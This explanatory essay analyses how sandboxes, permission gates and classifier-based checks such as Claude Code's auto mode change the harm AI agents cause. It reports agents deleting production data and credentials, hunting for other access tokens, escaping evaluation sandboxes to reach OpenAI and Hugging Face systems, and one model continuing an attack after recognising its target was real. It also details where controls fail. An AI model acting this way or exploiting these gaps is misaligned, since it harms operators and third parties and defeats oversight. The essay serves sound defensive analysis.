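# Constraining what AI agents can do and raising how often they succeed: what each does to risk

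## Two kinds of measure and the risk they act on

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little or no supervision. Companies give agents jobs such as fixing code, administering servers and handling customer requests. Some techniques that make agents fit for this work limit what they may do. A sandbox keeps an agent away from most of a computer, a permission gate stops certain commands, and a confirmation step requires a person to approve a deletion before it runs. Other techniques help an agent finish more of its tasks by having it check its own work, try again after a failure or plan further ahead. These techniques have quite different effects on the damage agents cause, though a vendor can describe any of them as making agents "more reliable". It is not obvious that retries or better planning change the damage at all.

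### How an agent acts

A language model only turns text into more text. Developers make it an agent by wrapping it in a program called a harness. *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the layer outside the model that manages its instructions, session state, tool interfaces and permissions. The model reads the user's request and writes a tool call, such as a shell command. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads, and the model writes its next call. This loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished or something else stops the loop.

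Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BeSafe-Bench*, a test of unsafe behavior by agents, write the same loop formally. At step *t* the environment is in a state *s<sub>t</sub>*, of which the agent sees only an observation *o<sub>t</sub>*. The agent picks an action *a<sub>t</sub>* on the basis of the instruction, that observation and the history of earlier actions and observations. The action then moves the environment to its next state:

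*s<sub>t+1</sub>* = *T*(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*)

where *T* stands for whatever rules the environment follows. The agent never sees the state itself, so it can delete a directory with nothing in its view to show that another team depends on it. The state also carries over. If step five removed the wrong files, step six starts from a system without them.

A wrong answer does harm only if a reader believes it and acts on it, but a wrong action has already changed something by the time anyone reads about it. In *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a submission to the US standards institute NIST, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish augmentation, where a person approves the output before it takes effect, from automation, where the output is the final action. They argue that an agent that succeeds on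 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when acting on its own. Automated agents have already caused losses. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite an agent from the coding company Replit that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and an agent in the code editor Cursor that erased the production database of the company PocketOS in 2026, along with the backup stored on the same volume.

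### Expected harm, and an example

The harm to expect from an agent over a given period is the product of three quantities:

**expected harm = exposure × harmful-action rate × severity**

Exposure is the number of tasks people give the agent. The harmful-action rate is the expected number of harmful actions that take effect per task. Severity is the average loss from one such action, after any recovery. The definition includes recovery because, as the PocketOS case shows, the same deletion command causes much less loss when a good backup survives than when the command deletes the backup too.

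An invented example will make the effects of different measures comparable. A company runs a maintenance agent on its servers. The agent does 1,000 tasks a month in one attempt each, and 80% succeed. Ten of the 1,000 runs contain one destructive action nobody asked for, such as deleting a directory that another service still uses, and each of these actions costs the company $5,000. The harmful-action rate is 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.01, and expected harm comes to

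1,000 × 0.01 × $5,000 = $50,000 a month.

None of these figures estimates anything about a real product.

The three factors are worth keeping separate. Rabanser and colleagues recommend measuring how often an agent breaks its constraints separately from how bad the consequences are, a split they take from risk assessment in the nuclear industry. An ordinary accuracy score counts a badly formatted report and a deleted production database as one failure each. Exposure also matters, because a count of accidents alone would make an unused agent look very safe. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that anyone comparing organizations on safety should calculate accident rates for a particular activity over a common period.

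The formula's weakness is that it uses averages. The maintenance agent could also average $50,000 a month in losses by causing one $1 million loss every 20 months. Few companies would regard the two situations as alike. In the second, staff might watch the agent for a year, see nothing go wrong, and conclude that its harmful-action rate was zero. A low observed rate is therefore weak evidence of low risk when a single action could be ruinous.

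### Sorting the measures

Techniques can be sorted by their effect on a fixed set of tasks. A *constraining measure* limits which actions take effect, or what they can damage, even when the agent has decided wrongly. A *success-raising measure* makes the agent complete its assigned task more often.

Suppose the maintenance agent is about to delete the directory that another service still uses. A permission gate that refuses deletions outside an approved list would block the deletion without correcting the agent's decision. This lowers the harmful-action rate. An hourly snapshot lets the deletion go through but makes it easy to repair, which lowers severity. A longer planning step might lead the agent to check which services use the directory and leave it alone, preventing the harm by changing the agent's decision. On the next task, the same planning step might only help the agent find the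 right configuration flag, which would not change harm.

Constraining measures act directly on the harmful-action rate or on severity. Success-raising measures act directly on the success rate, which is not in the formula, so the $50,000 in the example does not depend on the 80%. A success-raising measure can still lower expected harm, but only by lowering the harmful-action rate, which it does by removing errors that would have caused both failure and damage. How much of the damage comes from such errors is an empirical question.

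The tasks must stay fixed because people tend to give an improved agent more to do, which raises exposure and can hide the measure's effect on each task.

Abstention, the agent's own decision to refuse, stop or ask, is harder to classify. It counts as a constraining measure because it keeps a doubtful action from taking effect. But it depends on the judgment of the same model that was about to make the mistake. If the model doesn't detect the problem, it won't abstain, whereas a gate outside the model can still block the command.

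### Success and harm are separate outcomes

Judging a run on both whether it reached the goal and whether it broke a safety condition gives four possible results. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, defines them in terms that also apply to software agents. In a safe success, the agent completes the task without an unacceptable violation. In a safe failure, it does not complete the task, but nothing irreparable happens. In an unsafe failure, it does not complete the task and also causes harm or creates unacceptable risk. In an unsafe success, it completes the task through behavior that violates a safety rule, a procedure or the limits of its authority.

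Unsafe success is the outcome that ordinary testing misses. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, includes a task in which the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube entries from a browser's history. The agent can do this by removing only those entries or by wiping unrelated history too. Qu and colleagues built a more harmful case, in which a user asks in casual language for a tidy-up of a directory with five files. Two are trash, and another is an old file holding the only copy of the production credentials. A cautious agent removes the trash and asks about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five files in one trial, and the check for task success passed because the trash was gone.

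The success rate is the sum of safe and unsafe successes, as *SafeStage* (2026) sets out for robot manipulation, so it can rise through either. The violation rate misleads in a different way. The same paper warns that a robot may have few violations because it seldom acts, or because it fails before it reaches the dangerous part of the task. Both effects show up in the BeSafe-Bench results for GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI:

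| Share of GPT-5's runs (%) | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web sites | 9.64 | 14.94 | 15.42 | 60.00 |
| Android phone | 17.33 | 6.67 | 50.67 | 25.33 |
| Planning for a simulated robot | 24.84 | 40.99 | 5.59 | 28.57 |

In robot planning, GPT-5 completed about 66% of the tasks but broke a safety condition in more than three-fifths of those completions. On the phone, it stayed safe in 68% of runs, but it failed the task in most of those runs. Li and colleagues call the phone agents' safety rates artificially inflated, since the agents rarely got as far as the risky step. The percentages should not be carried over to everyday work because, although nobody attacked these agents, a language model had rewritten or extended the tasks so that each contained a risk, and GPT-5 itself was one of the graders. The finding that all four outcomes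 occur, in proportions that a success rate could not have revealed, does carry over.

The baseline of the maintenance example doesn't specify whether its ten destructive runs are among the successes or the failures, and the effect of a success-raising measure on expected harm depends on which they are. Suppose the measure turns half of all failures into clean successes, raising the success rate from 80% to 90%. If all ten destructive runs are among the 200 failures, and the measure rescues destructive failures as often as harmless ones, five of the ten disappear and expected harm falls from $50,000 to $25,000. If all ten are among the 800 successes, expected harm stays at $50,000, because those runs would pass any test of task success and the measure has nothing to correct in them.

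Constraining measures have the opposite weakness. A blocked agent may fail safely, doing no harm but leaving its task unfinished. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* divides safe failures into justified interventions and unnecessary interruptions. This distinction is useful for assessing proposals to make an agent safe by having it refuse most of its work.

### Reliability and safety in engineering

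Safety engineers debated the relationship between reliability and safety long before there were AI agents. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson of MIT argues that neither property implies the other. By reliability she means how likely a thing is to keep doing what its specification asks of it, for a given period and in given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning events that involve an unplanned and unacceptable loss. She rejects the assumption, which she considers among the most widespread in engineering, that a system becomes safer as it or its components become more reliable.

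Her example of a reliable system that was not safe is the Mars Polar Lander. When its landing legs deployed during descent, they produced spurious signals, as expected. The onboard software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the descent engines, and the craft crashed. The legs and the software had both met their requirements, but the designers had missed the interaction between them. The distinction also applies to whole systems. A chemical plant can make its product very reliably while releasing toxic material into the surroundings. Conduct can also be safe but unreliable by the definition, as when operators have prevented accidents by ignoring a prescribed procedure that was unsafe in the circumstances.

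Leveson explains the conflict by separating requirements, which come from the mission, from constraints on how the system may pursue it. A chemical plant's mission is to produce chemicals, and not poisoning the neighbors is a constraint. Sometimes doing better on one means doing worse on the other. Dulac and colleagues point out that aircraft carriers could reduce landing accidents by landing planes more slowly, only in perfect weather and only with the most experienced pilots, but this would sacrifice the training the carriers exist to provide. Leveson concludes, "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety."

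An agent's task corresponds to the mission, and the limits of what its user has authorized correspond to the constraints. The tidy-up that destroyed the credentials is a small-scale example of the same problem as the chemical plant.

Leveson's distinction depends partly on how success is defined. Rabanser and colleagues count safety as one of four dimensions of reliability, along with consistency, robustness and predictability, and a tester can write safety constraints into the definition of success. *OSGuard* counts a run as successful only if it completes the original task and passes the added safety checks. Raising the success rate then reduces violations of the listed constraints. A benchmark's designers can list them because they know which history entries or files they planted as traps, but a user who asks for a tidy-up rarely says which files are off limits and probably could not name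 them all. The distinction still applies to the constraints nobody wrote down, which may well be the ones that matter most in this domain.

### Four causes of dangerous actions

How much success-raising measures can reduce harm depends on why agents take harmful actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about an automatic check on the agent's commands, gives four reasons. An agent showing *overeager behavior* understands the goal and tries to help, but goes beyond what the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. An agent making an *honest mistake* misjudges how far the effects of an action reach, as when it treats a shared resource as a test copy. *Prompt injection* redirects the agent toward an attacker's ends through instructions planted in a file, web page or tool output. A *misaligned model* pursues a goal of its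 own.

The check that Anthropic describes handles all four cases in the same way, by blocking the action. This is a large advantage of constraining measures in general. A gate that stops the maintenance agent from deleting a shared directory does so whether the agent was careless, hijacked or trying too hard. The gate still has to recognize the deletion as dangerous, and it may do that better for some causes than for others, but it does not have to identify the cause.

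Raising task success is most likely to reduce risk when the risk comes from honest mistakes. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If that was the wrong job, deleting it would leave the user's job running and remove someone else's. An agent better at identifying the right job would avoid both the failure and the harm. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) suggests that such errors are common, and that agents seldom use an obviously inappropriate tool but more often apply a reasonable one to an incorrect, irrelevant or unauthorized resource. Better task performance should help agents avoid incorrect resources, but it may not keep them from unauthorized ones, because an unauthorized resource can be exactly what an agent needs to complete the task.

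The link is much weaker for prompt injection. Zhou and colleagues ran 20 combinations of harness and model through 328 office-type tasks, each with one planted risk, and judged completion separately from safety. Of the 6,560 runs, 4,461 triggered an unsafe signal, and 4,344 of these, about 97%, also completed the user's task. However, a prohibited attempt counted as unsafe even if it had no consequence, and some of the completion checks required little more than a readable file. Still, the hijacked agents rarely failed at the user's task, so there were few failures for a success-raising measure to prevent. A more capable model might notice planted instructions more often, but that would be resistance to manipulation, which a developer has to train and test for separately.

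Doing more tasks correctly also does not change a misaligned model's goals. Such a model might complete assigned tasks very well, if only to keep receiving them. Anthropic wrote, in the period of its Claude 4.6 models, that it did not see models pursuing their own goals in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for this.

The two kinds of measure can have opposite effects on overeager behavior. Qu and colleagues treat this behavior as a problem of authorization rather than capability, and one of their experiments supports this. They gave Claude Code pairs of tasks that were identical except that one version stated the scope of the user's consent. The agent overstepped in none of the runs with the statement and in 17.1% of those without it. It could evidently do the work within bounds, but sometimes inferred them wrongly when they weren't stated. In *SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark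 built to elicit overeager behavior, about one in five harmless requests led to it across 20 pairings of agent and model. That rate reflects the choice of scenarios and would presumably be lower in ordinary use.

How often an agent takes harmful actions depends on its harness as well as its model. In tests by Qu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the harness. The rates were lowest in the harness that stops to ask before continuing, but harnesses also differ in their prompts and tools, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of asking.

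Another case from Anthropic's log shows how pursuing success can make matters worse. An agent ran into an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking permission, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. A test of task success would have recorded a failure if the agent had stopped at the error, but a success if it had found a working token, even though that token might have belonged to another job. If the maintenance agent's ten destructive actions are also steps to get past obstacles, a measure that rewards finishing and ignores the means could raise the success rate above 80% but also the number of destructive actions above ten.

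## Sandboxes: limiting what an agent can reach

A sandbox is a restricted environment for running an agent's commands. Whoever sets it up decides in advance which files the commands can read or change and which internet sites they can contact, and software outside the model enforces those limits. If the maintenance agent tries to delete a directory outside the limits, the command fails whether or not anyone recognizes that the deletion is a mistake.

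### How a sandbox works

Claude Code's sandboxed shell is one example. A shell is a program that carries out typed commands. When the agent writes a command, the harness runs it inside the sandbox, using the isolation software Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux. The operating system then checks every attempt to open, change or delete a file. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, a command can by default write only to the agent's working directory and its subfolders. It can read almost everything on the computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the user excludes them.

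Network requests go through a proxy, a program that runs outside the sandbox and checks the requested site against a list of approved ones. The list starts empty, and Claude Code asks the user when a command first requests a new site.

The limits also apply to child processes, which are programs started by other programs. Suppose the maintenance agent runs a cleanup script, and the script starts a second program that deletes a directory elsewhere on the server. A permission check would miss the deletion because it examines only the text of the command, which contains just the script's name. The operating system applies the sandbox's limits to the script and to every program it starts, directly or indirectly, so the deletion fails.

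Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that file limits and network limits each close a gap in the other. With file limits alone, an agent hijacked by prompt injection could read a private key and send it to the attacker. With network limits alone, the agent could escape the sandbox, for instance by altering a startup file that another program later runs without restrictions.

Even with both in place, the proxy checks only the name of the site. It does not decrypt the traffic, so it cannot distinguish a program downloading a library from one uploading the company's source code. Anthropic warns that approving a domain as broad as github.com can let data leak, and that code in the sandbox may be able to disguise which site it is contacting.

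### Around the shell or around the whole agent

An agent can also act outside the shell. Claude Code has built-in tools for reading and editing files, and it can call MCP servers, which are separate programs that connect it to outside services. Sandboxing the shell does not restrict either of these. The built-in tools follow permission rules instead, and the MCP servers run on the computer without restriction. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore describes the sandboxed shell as not enough by itself for fully unattended work and recommends a boundary around the whole agent.

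| Boundary | What runs inside it | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed shell | Shell commands and their child processes | Files and services that the agent's other tools can reach |
| Sandbox around the whole agent process | The shell, file tools and MCP servers | The host's kernel, which the agent shares |
| Container | The agent and its development environment | The shared kernel, and any host directories or credentials the operator makes available |
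| Virtual machine | The agent and its own operating system | The software that runs the virtual machine, and anything the operator makes available |

The kernel is the core of the operating system, through which every program reaches files and hardware. A container gives the agent its own view of the file system and network but uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let a program escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates a virtual machine's isolation as excellent when correctly set up, but with high performance overhead. gVisor, an intermediate option, intercepts a container's requests before they reach the host's kernel. It barely slows pure computation but can make work that constantly opens and closes files 10 to 200 times slower.

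Strengthening a sandbox does not protect what is inside it with the agent. If an operator puts a production password in a virtual machine, an agent running there can use it. The usual remedy is to keep credentials outside the sandbox and have a proxy add them to approved requests. Anthropic's incident log describes an agent that responded to an authentication error by searching for other access tokens. With this setup, such an agent would find none. It could still misuse whatever the proxy lets it do, so in the cloud version of Claude Code, the proxy for code repositories also inspects requests. For example, it checks that the agent pushes changes only to the branch the user configured.

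### What a sandbox adds to other controls

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured how many dangerous commands get through with and without a sandbox. In the design tested, a planner drafts actions and a policy gate allows them, refuses them or refers them to a person. An executor then runs the approved actions, and an auditor reviews the record. The benchmark has 313 cases, including 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 122 disguised dangerous operations, such as a command that refers to a protected file by an unusual form of its path. The other 63 cases tamper with approvals or break parts of the system to see whether it fails safely.

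The main results concern the 122 disguised operations, five of which could not have run on any system. With direct execution, 98.3% of the other 117 got through. A simple gate that matched the text of commands against rules reduced this to 43.6%, and the full design without a sandbox reduced it to 30.8%, or 36 operations. Adding the operating system's sandbox stopped 27 of those 36, which brought the rate down to 7.7%.

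The last step is the most informative because it changes only the sandbox. It probably understates what a sandbox can do, since Jing added the sandbox after everything else and its measured effect includes only attacks the gate had missed. The finding also fits the mechanism. A gate that reads text can miss an unfamiliar way of naming a file, but the operating system must identify the file before a command can access it.

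The benchmark starts from a fixed set of proposed actions instead of having a language model produce the attacks, so its results do not depend on which model an agent uses. In a separate comparison, Jing told three models to require approval for anything dangerous and had each judge 150 cases five times. Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56 and GPT-6 Astra all 59. These figures, like those for the gate, count a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that no independent person is there to answer it. An attentive human reviewer would presumably have stopped some of the attacks in both cases.

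The 7.7% is less reliable than the comparison with 30.8% suggests, because it comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. Jing then ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable test, five (7.6%) took effect. The totals agree, but the five attacks that the model predicted would succeed were not the five that did. Three of the five that succeeded deleted files inside the agent's own workspace. Another deleted a decoy file outside it, on a different drive, without any error message. Jing's model relied on the false assumption that a sandbox that blocks writing to a location also blocks deleting there.

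Jing also ran attacks with the real sandbox switched on and off. In 88 usable pairs, 45 attacks were refused with the sandbox on but executed with it off, and none went the other way. Switching it off also removed the approval step, so file limits may not account for all 45. Every test ran on one Windows machine, and Jing both designed and evaluated the system. I trust the direction and rough size of the effect more than the exact percentages. The percentages also don't measure how often agents take harmful actions, because the commands were deliberate attacks rather than a sample of what agents do at work.

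### Harm that stays within the limits

A sandbox allows harmful changes as well as useful ones inside the area where the agent may work. In the tidy-up case from Qu and colleagues, the two trash files were in the same directory as the only copy of the production credentials, so any file limit that let the agent delete the trash would normally have let it delete the credentials too. The three workspace deletions in Jing's test are the same kind of loss.

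The other gap is that a sandbox has to leave open the channels the task requires. If the maintenance agent administers a database, the sandbox has to let it connect, and the agent can send a command to drop a table over the same connection it uses to check the table's size. Blocking the connection would prevent the harm, but the agent could no longer do its job. A hijacked agent can likewise send data to any approved site that accepts uploads.

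The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes five boundaries at which isolation can fail: those between the agent and its user, its tools, the execution of its actions, other agents and the wider environment. A sandbox mainly protects the execution boundary. It cannot prevent an instruction planted in a tool's output from redirecting the agent, but it can limit what the agent then does.

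In the maintenance example, suppose that six of the ten destructive actions each month would fall outside the boundary and four inside it. A sandbox that held would block the six, lowering the harmful-action rate from 0.01 to 0.004. Expected harm would then be

1,000 × 0.004 × $5,000 = $20,000 a month,

down from $50,000. This assumes that every action costs the same. If the six outside the boundary cost $7,000 each, because they hit systems that other teams share, and the four inside cost $2,000, the original total is still $50,000 but the sandbox reduces it to $8,000. If the agent's own workspace holds the most valuable data, the saving is smaller than $30,000. A company therefore needs to know where its expensive losses would occur before it can say what a sandbox is worth.

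### When the boundary is not real

All of these calculations are valid only if the agent cannot get past the sandbox's boundary. In two sets of incidents that came to light in July 2026, agents being tested in environments meant to be isolated reached real systems.

OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations, which ask a model to break into a practice target, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's models got around the controls separating them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service for installing software packages, which was connected to the internet. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but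 the agents got out by exploiting flaws in that service, including some that were previously unknown.

The agents also had a reason to keep looking for one. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they improvised during the incident. An agent that persists with an impossible task will test a boundary much harder than an agent that finishes early or gives up.

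OpenAI staff noticed disallowed internet access as early as late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. At OpenAI's request, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published a separate analysis, but Fortune (2026) noted that it covered only July 7 to 13. Public knowledge of the earlier weeks therefore comes largely from OpenAI's own account.

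OpenAI has since built network controls meant to ensure that compromising one service is no longer enough to reach the internet. In its August account, it was still putting more isolated sandboxes in place for workloads that run untrusted code. It is also building automated tests that continuously attack its isolation, and it now requires that the reasoning of its more capable models be monitored whenever they use tools in training or evaluation.

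Anthropic's failure was simpler because its models did not need to break out of anything. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems, belonging to three organizations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the access to a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet connection, but the machines had one.

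The false statement may have done more damage than silence would have. Because the models had been told that everything was simulated, they initially mistook real companies' systems for part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognizing that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic had reached two affected organizations by the time of its disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Six runs in 141,006 is a very low rate, and an operator could have learned almost nothing from it about whether the boundary existed.

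Anthropic initially judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a September assessment, it conceded that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe. I think both descriptions are right, because the models behaved badly and a closed network connection would still have contained them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic has since moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and added an automatic monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the run and alerts a person. It asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real runs begin. Testers must also phrase limits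 as instructions, such as telling a model not to use the internet, rather than as claims about the environment that may be false.

These conditions were unusual, since the models had instructions to attack things and the evaluations ran without the normal safeguards. A maintenance agent can lose its sandbox for more ordinary reasons, such as a missing software package. If the sandbox in Claude Code cannot start, the program by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. In an unattended run, the warning may go unread. An administrator can change a setting so that the program instead fails to start.

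### The cost in blocked work

A sandbox also blocks legitimate work. In Jing's benchmark it stopped 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%, while the policy gate stopped none. The gate's rules permitted work in a temporary area outside the sandbox's writable directory, so the gate approved actions that the sandbox then blocked. If a sandbox stopped the maintenance agent's tasks at the same rate, about 89 of the 800 that succeed each month would instead fail until someone changed the configuration.

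Configuring the sandbox can prevent some of these problems. Common tools for managing servers and installing software need to write outside the project directory, and an administrator can give them access to specific paths. Other tools cannot run in a sandbox. When a command fails for this reason, Claude Code can offer to run it outside the sandbox with the user's approval, but an organization that disables this option has to list the exceptions in advance or do without those tasks. A sandbox that suits the work can also save effort. Anthropic's staff saw 84% fewer permission prompts with sandboxing.

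Exceptions reduce safety because each one puts part of the system back within the agent's reach. Suppose the company lets the maintenance agent write to a shared directory so that it can clear old logs there. If two of the six deletions that the sandbox had been blocking were aimed at that directory, they now take effect, and expected harm rises from $20,000 to $30,000 a month.

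## Permission gates: deciding which actions may run

A permission gate checks an agent's tool call before the harness runs it, and then allows the call, refuses it or refers it to a person. A sandbox applies the same limits to every command, so it cannot let an agent delete an old log file while preventing it from deleting live data in the same directory. A gate can do this if it can tell the two apart.

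### Withheld tools, fixed rules and case-by-case judgment

The simplest way to stop an agent from misusing a tool is not to give it the tool. This follows the principle of least privilege, an old rule of computer security that a program should have only the authority its current task requires. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) gives the example of an email agent that has to summarize a message and does not need to send, forward or delete anything. If it has tools for those actions while it reads a message from an attacker, only the model's resistance to planted instructions protects the user. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because an outsider can trick it into misusing its authority.

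Iyer and Babu built a system that gives an agent a high-risk tool only when the task needs it and a trusted step has authorized its use, for instance by confirming the recipient of an email. They tested it in a simulated office with 100 tools and an artificial agent that obeyed every planted instruction it could. All the attacks succeeded when the agent had every tool, and 25% succeeded when it had only the tools its next step required. None succeeded when high-risk tools also required authorization. The 25% and zero success rates were the same when seven hosted language models replaced the artificial agent.

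The zero follows from the design, since an agent cannot call a tool it does not have. It also depends on attackers being unable to forge the authorization. If the text of an email can mark its own sender as a confirmed recipient, the protection disappears. Withholding a tool is not an option when the task requires it. The maintenance agent has to delete files, so the company cannot prevent the destructive actions by removing its ability to delete.

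Fixed rules allow finer distinctions. In Claude Code, a rule denying `Bash`, the shell tool, removes it from the tools available to the model. A rule denying `Bash(rm *)` leaves the shell available but blocks commands that match the pattern, such as those using `rm` to delete files. According to Anthropic, the program enforces these rules, not the model, so nothing in a prompt can relax them, and deny rules hold even in the mode that otherwise bypasses permission checks. Their weakness, like that of the simple gate Jing tested, is that they match text, so they can miss a short Python program that deletes a directory without containing `rm`.

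Users also write allow rules that are too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for the shell. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can run any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

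A model can instead judge each action in context, including what the user asked for, which a list of patterns cannot take into account. However, this requires computation, and the model's errors are harder to predict. Claude Code's auto mode uses a model in this way, and Anthropic has published its design and error rates in some detail.

### How auto mode handles an action

Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts interactive sessions in auto mode by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A downloaded project's settings file cannot turn the checks off. If the file specifies bypass mode, the session starts in manual mode, where the user reviews every action.

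Anthropic's auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers. The first tier is always allowed. It covers tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and anything permitted by the user's own narrow allow rules. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules. The second tier covers edits to files inside the project directory. These also run without a check, because Anthropic considers them routine and the user can review them through version control (software that keeps successive versions of files). The third tier covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and the launch of subagents, which are further agents that take over part of a task. A language model acting as a classifier decides whether these actions may run. According to Anthropic, deny rules and rules that explicitly require a prompt apply before the classifier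 does.

The classifier's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, including mass deletion, disabling logs, scanning for usable credentials and changing shared jobs that the agent did not create. They also tell the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so a request to clean up branches does not authorize deleting a batch of them. The classifier has to assess a command's real effect as well as its wording, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier must consider the script's contents. This partly closes the gap that text matching leaves, but it may not help with a script that was already on the server, because the classifier does not receive the contents of files the agent has read.

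The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's own prose because an agent might argue persuasively but wrongly for a dangerous action, for example by asserting that a target belongs to it. It removes tool outputs because planted instructions arrive through them. A separate detector scans those outputs before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like a prompt injection attempt. When Anthropic tried including the agent's prose and the tool outputs, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls gave the fewest misses, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for. With the chosen design, however, if an agent cancels job abc123, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that name in a query result or made it up.

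The classifier decides in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass and need no further review. The rest go to a second stage, where the classifier reasons about the same input before deciding.

When the classifier blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer approach, not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in. In an unattended run, the program ends instead. Because a single refusal does not end the session, a mistaken one usually means only that the agent has to try again. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants one of them has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

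### Error rates on Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic published its first error rates in early 2026. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the full system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. The first stage alone would have missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones.

For the maintenance agent, a 17% miss rate would let through 1.7 of the ten destructive actions each month and leave expected harm of

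1,000 × 0.0017 × $5,000 = $8,500 a month,

down from $50,000. Suppose the agent takes 50 actions per task, or 50,000 a month. Nearly all of them are harmless, so a false-block rate of 0.4% means about 200 needless stops. The gate would then block about eight dangerous actions and 200 harmless ones, and 24 out of every 25 refusals would be mistaken. An administrator who looked only at the refusals might well conclude that the gate was useless, although it had prevented $41,500 of harm.

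On the same figures, using the first stage alone would reduce expected harm further, to $3,300, but would cause 4,250 needless stops. The second stage avoids 4,050 of these but adds $5,200 in expected harm. This is worthwhile if a needless stop costs the company more than about $1.28, which it probably does if a person has to deal with it.

The calculation treats each dangerous action as a single attempt, but a blocked agent can try again. If it proposed three equally dangerous variants and the classifier judged each independently, the chance that at least one would get through would be 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Judgments on similar commands would probably agree more often than independent ones, and Anthropic says the agent usually finds an alternative after a mistaken refusal, so 43% is closer to a worst case than an estimate.

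The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only about nine misses among 52 actions. A standard 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, or $5,000 to $15,000 a month in the example. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused at the time or that someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and a classifier might miss a larger share of those.

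Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. In one case, a user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier accepted this as permission for a force-push, a command that overwrites a project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to fix this, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

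Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, including whether a code repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is good evidence that the changes helped, but it doesn't mean the 17% miss rate has fallen to 7%, because Apollo's attacks were malicious by design and the 52 actions in the earlier test came from an agent trying to help.

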